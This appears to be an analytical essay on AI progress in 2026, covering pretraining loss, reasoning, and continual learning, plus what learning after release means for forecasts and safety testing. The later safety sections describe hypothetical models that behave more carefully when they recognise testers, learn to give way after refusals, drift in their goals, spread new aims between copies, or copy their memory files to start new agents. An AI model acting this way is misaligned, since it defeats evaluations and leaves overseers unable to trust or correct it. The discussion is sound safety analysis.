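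Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. The measurement has weaknesses, since OpenAI used a small sample of its own code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

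Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his own company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared them with capability using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The Japanese site oaoage lists this comparison in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
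| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so the 15.5 points between them must come from later training and from reasoning before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4.5 still scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, probably in large part because of its better pretraining. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

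Pretraining has mattered more in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as rare confirmation from a closed company that pretraining still yields gains. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the bend. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it succeeded around March, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power at once.

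Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han caution that good data may matter less for large models, and that better recipes may matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves 10 per cent in a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. If real designs behave like this, there is no fixed split between the gains from ideas and the gains from computing power.

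### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. Reasoning may not account for the full 8-point difference. The last record by a model without it dates from February 2025, so the comparison misses most of the period. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the start of the faster growth to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

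Pairs of related models are more informative. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same day, and the one trained to reason scored 5.7 points higher. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computation on each answer than the standard versions. This added 0.3 points to GPT-5's score from Epoch AI, 1.8 to GPT-5.2's, 2.1 to GPT-5.4's and 3.0 to GPT-5.5's. These differences are within the margins of error, but all are small compared with 14 points a year. Extra thinking time by itself therefore explains little, and training a model to use that time well probably explains much more.

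METR has a related hypothesis about why OpenAI's text-prediction loss broke from its trend in the 2026 data while the capability indexes stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model could then predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from a long chain of reasoning.

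Reinforcement learning is hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI points out, it grew in the same few months that models began to reason and companies began to spend more computation on answers. One hint comes from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Progress on it hasn't accelerated. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies haven't directed their recent reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits.

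### Longer context and better agent software

Models have become better at using long contexts. On MRCR with eight hidden items, Astra scored 96.3 per cent at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8 for Sol. But I know of no study that measures how much this contributed to gains on the general indexes. A FrontierMath problem takes a tiny part of a context window, and when Epoch AI gave five models more working context in its board game, only one clearly benefited. Longer context may have helped indirectly, because a model that reasons for 100,000 tokens needs a window that can hold them at an affordable price.

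Agent software can greatly affect results on a single test, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But nobody outside the companies can tell how much each factor contributed to a whole release. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and publishes no version with one of them removed. AI's own help with research has also contributed to recent gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this contribution using internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

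### Impressive and useful

In the December 2025 essay that Grilo reproduced, Patel wrote that models were getting "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" but more useful only at the slower rate that sceptics predict. As evidence, he cited AI companies' revenue, which he put four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that office workers earn each year. He expected that revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

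Revenue has since grown faster than forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The gap between AI revenue and office wages is now between two and three orders of magnitude, so this part of Patel's argument now looks much weaker. Sales are an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, because firms also pay for tools they are only trying out.

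Programmers' output gives a more direct test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't reverse a larger share of them. But the order itself may have led developers to split their work into smaller changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't keep pace. Most of the extra code evidently didn't become products that people wanted.

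METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Although the two models are only four months and 7.5 index points apart, the more impressive one was also much more useful here. However, it is easy to check whether a program runs faster, so the result may not hold for tasks that are harder to check.

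Results are worse on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from index scores with the figures OpenAI and Google report for AI's work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may arise because staff give models messier tasks than benchmarks do.

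Patel therefore seems right that benchmarks greatly overstate how useful models are, but wrong about how slowly their usefulness would grow.

### Generalisation and sample efficiency

Missing experience could explain much of why models fall short at work, but other weaknesses can cause the same errors. Suppose a model gets the date on a hospital's invoice wrong a week after a manager corrected the same mistake. The simplest check is to put the correction in the prompt and run the task several more times. If the date is now always right, the model lacked the information, but if errors remain, a better memory would not have been enough.

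For instance, the model may apply the correction to hospitals but not to a clinic that a hospital owns. To the manager this looks like forgetting, but Sutskever would call it poor generalisation. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, sees evidence of poor generalisation in how companies improve their models. They spend billions of dollars on doctors and other experts who write questions and worked answers for exactly the abilities that then improve. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this view.

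The new theorems are a good reason for doubt, because no expert could have written out the answer in advance. But models have had more reinforcement learning in mathematics than in most subjects, so the theorems don't show that skill carries over to invoicing. An experimenter could keep every correction in the context and vary the cases. If the model fails on clinics even with the rule and the reason for it in the context, the problem is generalisation. The problem is sample efficiency if the model needs ten corrections in the context to learn what a new clerk learns from one.

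### Reliability and self-checking

An agent can also know a rule and break it occasionally. If it fails at a constant rate, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its time horizon. With Opus 4.5's horizon of 290 minutes, it would finish 80 per cent of tasks that take 93 minutes, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about four minutes. A firm that can't tolerate more than one failure in a hundred would find such an agent nearly useless for long jobs, however good its memory.

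By the same formula, every doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate per hour. If horizons double every four months, the rate falls by a factor of eight each year, so unreliability is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle. An engineer could distinguish unreliability from forgetting by running one job twenty times from the same starting point. Errors at different steps each time suggest unreliability. If the agent always breaks the one rule that its last summary left out, the cause is forgetting.

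Self-checking is a stronger candidate for the bottleneck. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, so models have probably had less training in this kind of judgement. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

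A model may not have to check its own work if a proof checker, a second model or a colleague can do it. This works for proofs but less well in an office, where the colleague's time soon becomes the limit. The small rise in software releases may reflect this. A model with poor judgement also looks forgetful, because it writes the wrong lesson in its notes and repeats the mistake. Researchers can distinguish poor judgement from forgetting by telling the model after every attempt whether it succeeded. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ACE's playbook helped Qwen only when it had correct solutions to learn from, which suggests that judging its own work was a large part of the problem there.

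### Training environments and computing power

Many failures may occur simply because a model never practised that kind of work. OpenAI gave Astra targeted training for professional settings, and it scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, compared with 18.1 for Sol. If more practice environments keep producing gains like this, companies could solve much of the problem by paying for them.

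Patel objects that nobody will build a training environment for every laboratory's slides. He also cites Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Progress since then makes that estimate look too pessimistic, unless pretraining produced most of the 2026 gains. A company could test the role of practice by training a model on invoicing at a hundred other firms and then giving it to our manager. If the model soon works as well as her experienced clerk, it had lacked practice. If it only matches a good new hire, it still lacks what the clerk learned at this firm.

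The case for computing power rests on the bend in OpenAI's loss curve, which may reflect the use of a large backlog of chips. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a counterexample from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. That is much less than people tend to assume. However, his figure covers only single training runs, not the experiments that precede them or the computing power used to serve customers.

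A shortage of computing power most resembles a memory problem when a provider shortens the context or summarises it early to save money, because the customer then sees a model that forgets. Running the same weights with a much larger budget and nothing deleted would show whether the forgetting came from the model itself or from the provider's cost-cutting.

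## What would learning after release change for forecasts and safety tests?

A model that learned a job as well as a person does would be worth far more to its users, and many forecasts therefore depend on when such models arrive. These models would also be harder to test, because the model a customer uses in June would differ from the one its developer tested in January.

### Predictions and the position in December 2026

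In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was the video editor with six months' experience, which he later raised with Amodei. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he put even odds on the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer early that year and then speed up research so much that ideas otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within months.

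Two people at Anthropic sounded more confident, according to quotes in Transformer. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

| Forecaster | Made | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job like a person | Even odds by 2032 |
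| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | A "satisfying" solution | 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI matches a video editor with six months' experience | 2027 to early 2029 |

Douglas's prediction has almost certainly failed by Patel's standard. Patel said in November 2026 that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Douglas was partly right by a looser standard, since the newest models improve with practice at a long board game, using only notes and summaries.

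In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed a third standard with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. According to 张's Chinese report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, they expect the gap between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point continual learning would really be solved. O'Neill described a product already close to this pace. The software company Cursor tests a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours and releases it if it does better. But like monthly retraining, hourly updates to a shared model could miss what one customer wants.

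Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In his 2025 essay, he expected AI to learn on the job first, which would then lead to rapid progress. He now expects AI to automate AI research first, and general abilities to follow. His evidence includes Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

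That figure measures how much research AI does, not whether the research will produce a model that learns like an employee. A critic objected that AI can optimise only what someone has found a reliable way to measure. Patel answered that such measures exist, including how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. If he is right, automated researchers could work directly on making models learn faster. O'Neill worries that the next step may need a new kind of algorithm, which current models may be unable to invent.

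In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to Kokotajlo and to Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in late November. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that models' inefficient use of data "will melt away relatively quickly" afterwards. Erdil puts the chance of such a runaway process within three years at only 10 to 20 per cent, because he doubts that better software alone can multiply progress while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree more about how far research can go without more chips and data than about learning on the job.

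The date may also matter less than these forecasts assume. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described the view that more training will make up for the lack of continual learning. On this view, models may need a million times as many examples as people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This argument holds only for skills that many customers need.

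### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel also argued in the 2025 essay that progress could be very fast. A company could put copies of one model to work in every occupation, let each copy learn its job, and combine what they learned in a single model. That model would know every job its copies had done, whereas people can't merge their memories. Patel thought it might become superintelligent without any better algorithm.

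Patel's other expectations weaken the argument. He expected the first version to be flawed, so its copies would have little learning to pool. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also suspected that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. Suppose the error rate falls with the number of copies N as N^(−0.1), an exponent chosen only for illustration. A thousand copies would then have about half the error rate of one copy, and a million would have about a quarter. A company with a million copies would still gain a lot, but most of the gain would come from the first thousand.

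In a comment on the 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ operations. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. He argued that if models could learn as efficiently as the best people while using the same computation as a brain, one such run would produce something vastly superhuman. Until that happens, he reasoned, models must either learn less from each example than people do or use more computation on it.

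At Epoch AI's estimate of 35 million tokens per worker, a million copies would produce 35 trillion tokens a year to pool, somewhat less than DeepSeek used to train V4.1-Flash. One ordinary training pass over that text would therefore be affordable. If efficient learning took a hundred times as much computation per token, learning from the same text would take as much computation every year as nearly 80 V4.1-Flash training runs. A rich company could perhaps pay for that with a small model, but probably not with its largest.

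Merging the lessons is also unsolved. According to 张, O'Neill said that a model loses general abilities after hundreds of small updates with either supervised fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, which is related to the self-distillation methods. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. This is a practitioner's report without published figures, but it covers long sequences of small lessons, which the published experiments mostly leave out.

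In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel expects companies to solve the merging problem eventually. The leader would then attract more users, learn from their work and move further ahead. Customers would find it hard to leave, because they would have to give up a model with months of experience and train a new one. Many firms will not want to share their data, so he expects developers to offer discounts to those that do and perhaps withhold the best models from the rest. Pooling this learning could therefore give one company a lasting lead even if it never causes an intelligence explosion.

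### How a safety test goes out of date

Before a release, testers may try to make a model write malware and record how often it refuses. As long as the weights stay fixed, the result applies to the model that customers get. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then keeps learning from users.

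Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who protest against a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, so it learns to give way to protests. It may also learn to recognise testers by their systematic questions and behave more carefully with them than with anyone else. After six months, the test report is wrong on all three points, even though nobody in this example attacked the system.

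Ordinary forgetting could do similar damage, because a model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* found that examples with large gradients, which would change the weights most, harmed safety training more than others and pushed models back towards how they behaved before that training. Leaving those examples out preserved much more of the safety training. A model can also keep its tendency to refuse but stop applying it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model that learns to classify a request differently, so that the request no longer triggers a refusal.

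Epoch AI warned in July that a model able to learn on the fly could acquire dangerous capabilities after its release. New abilities are a problem even when the weights are frozen. Some models now play Epoch's board game better after practice, although only their notes have changed. A tester who let them play only twice would underestimate them, so tests for dangerous abilities should already include practice.

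Changes in a model's aims are more speculative. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from June 2026, describes three ways they could happen. The job may reward bad conduct, just as hourly billing can make people less honest about their time. An agent whose goals conflict may reason about which comes first and save its conclusion, whereas a model without memory loses such thoughts when the session ends. If copies share a memory or weight updates, one copy's new aim can spread to the others. The post acknowledges that other researchers doubt agents will question their main goals. The first of the three ways requires the fewest assumptions, since training already shapes behaviour through rewards.

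### Harmless facts with large effects

Developers may not be able to keep a model safe by checking the material it learns from and discarding anything dangerous. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans described a model fine-tuned on innocuous personal facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. The facts fit Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. The training data would have passed a very thorough safety audit, because no single fact was harmful.

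After learning a new fact, a model can also apply it in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* used 1,320 unusual texts to study this effect, which it calls priming. In three families of models, the probability a model gave to a text's key words before training predicted how strong the priming would be. A developer could use that probability to spot risky updates in advance. The paper also offers two ways to weaken priming, by rewriting the text or by altering the update.

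What a model reads about AI may also affect how it behaves. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites work by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which training on invented documents about misbehaving AI made models misbehave more. Documents about well-behaved AI may have the opposite effect. OpenAI notes that this earlier work didn't test leading models or check whether the effect survives their later training. A coding agent that learned from everything it read would read many documents of both kinds.

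Researchers chose the training material in all three cases, so we can't tell from the results how often everyday work would cause such changes. The results still show that inspecting the data is a poor substitute for testing the trained model.

### What an auditor can read and undo

Notes and long contexts also change a model's behaviour, but a person can examine them much more easily than changes to its weights.

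| Where the lesson is stored | Can an auditor read it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Usually | Delete the entry |
| Long context | Yes, if there is time to | Cut the passage or start a new session |
| Trained cache | Not directly | Detach the cache |
| Adapter for one customer | No | Detach the adapter, with all its lessons |
| Shared weights | No | Restore an older version, losing every later lesson |

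*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) tests whether individual notes in an agent's stored knowledge are harmful. The researchers froze the stored knowledge partway through a sequence of tasks, such as after 30 of 40 database questions. They then ran the later tasks with all the notes and with one removed, and repeated each comparison five times. A note is harmful if the agent does better without it.

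The method needs more runs as notes accumulate. Testing 1,000 notes on ten later tasks with five repeats takes 50,000 runs, and can still miss two notes that are harmful only together. An auditor who reads the notes may not understand them if the next model invents its own shorthand, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Deleting a note also leaves behind any other notes the agent based on it.

Text is the more dangerous medium in one respect, because an agent whose acquired character is stored in a few files could copy them and start new agents with the same character, without stealing any weights. The post on safety and alignment still favors text overall, because a monitor can check what an agent has chosen to remember as well as what it is doing. An agent with a good record of its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest.

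### Testing after release

Patel concludes that governments should not yet commit to rules built around a single test before release. If they want safety tests, he would have them inspect developers every month or quarter. If a model updated daily, customers would use about 90 versions between quarterly inspections. If 500 companies each had a model that updated every minute, they would produce 720,000 new versions a day. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk abstract, makes the same point about training: many methods for aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change.

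The Oxford piece proposes logging what a model learns and retesting it automatically once it has drifted too far from the tested version. It also suggests keeping safety behaviour in a separate part of the network that doesn't learn. It is hard to choose a measure of drift, because a model trained on a dictator's favourite soup might answer nearly every ordinary question as before. Another suggestion is to check whether the internal features behind refusals survive each update, but researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking these features as a model learns.

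If a model learns from everything, frequent testing could teach it to pass the tests. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. Composer's cycle suggests that a developer could run safety tests as well as performance tests on every candidate and release only those that pass both. This would catch sudden changes better than slow ones, unless the developer compares each candidate with the original release, not just the previous version.

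It is uncertain whether the public will get models that change freely. According to the post on safety and alignment, this is somewhat unlikely, and companies will probably keep such models internal and release tested snapshots of them. Patel expects pressure against keeping models internal. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before the public release in June 2026, and if models learned mainly from customers, a similar delay would give competitors four months of extra experience. Releasing snapshots would keep pre-release tests meaningful for customers, but the model that changes most would be working inside the company, where outside testers may have little access to it.
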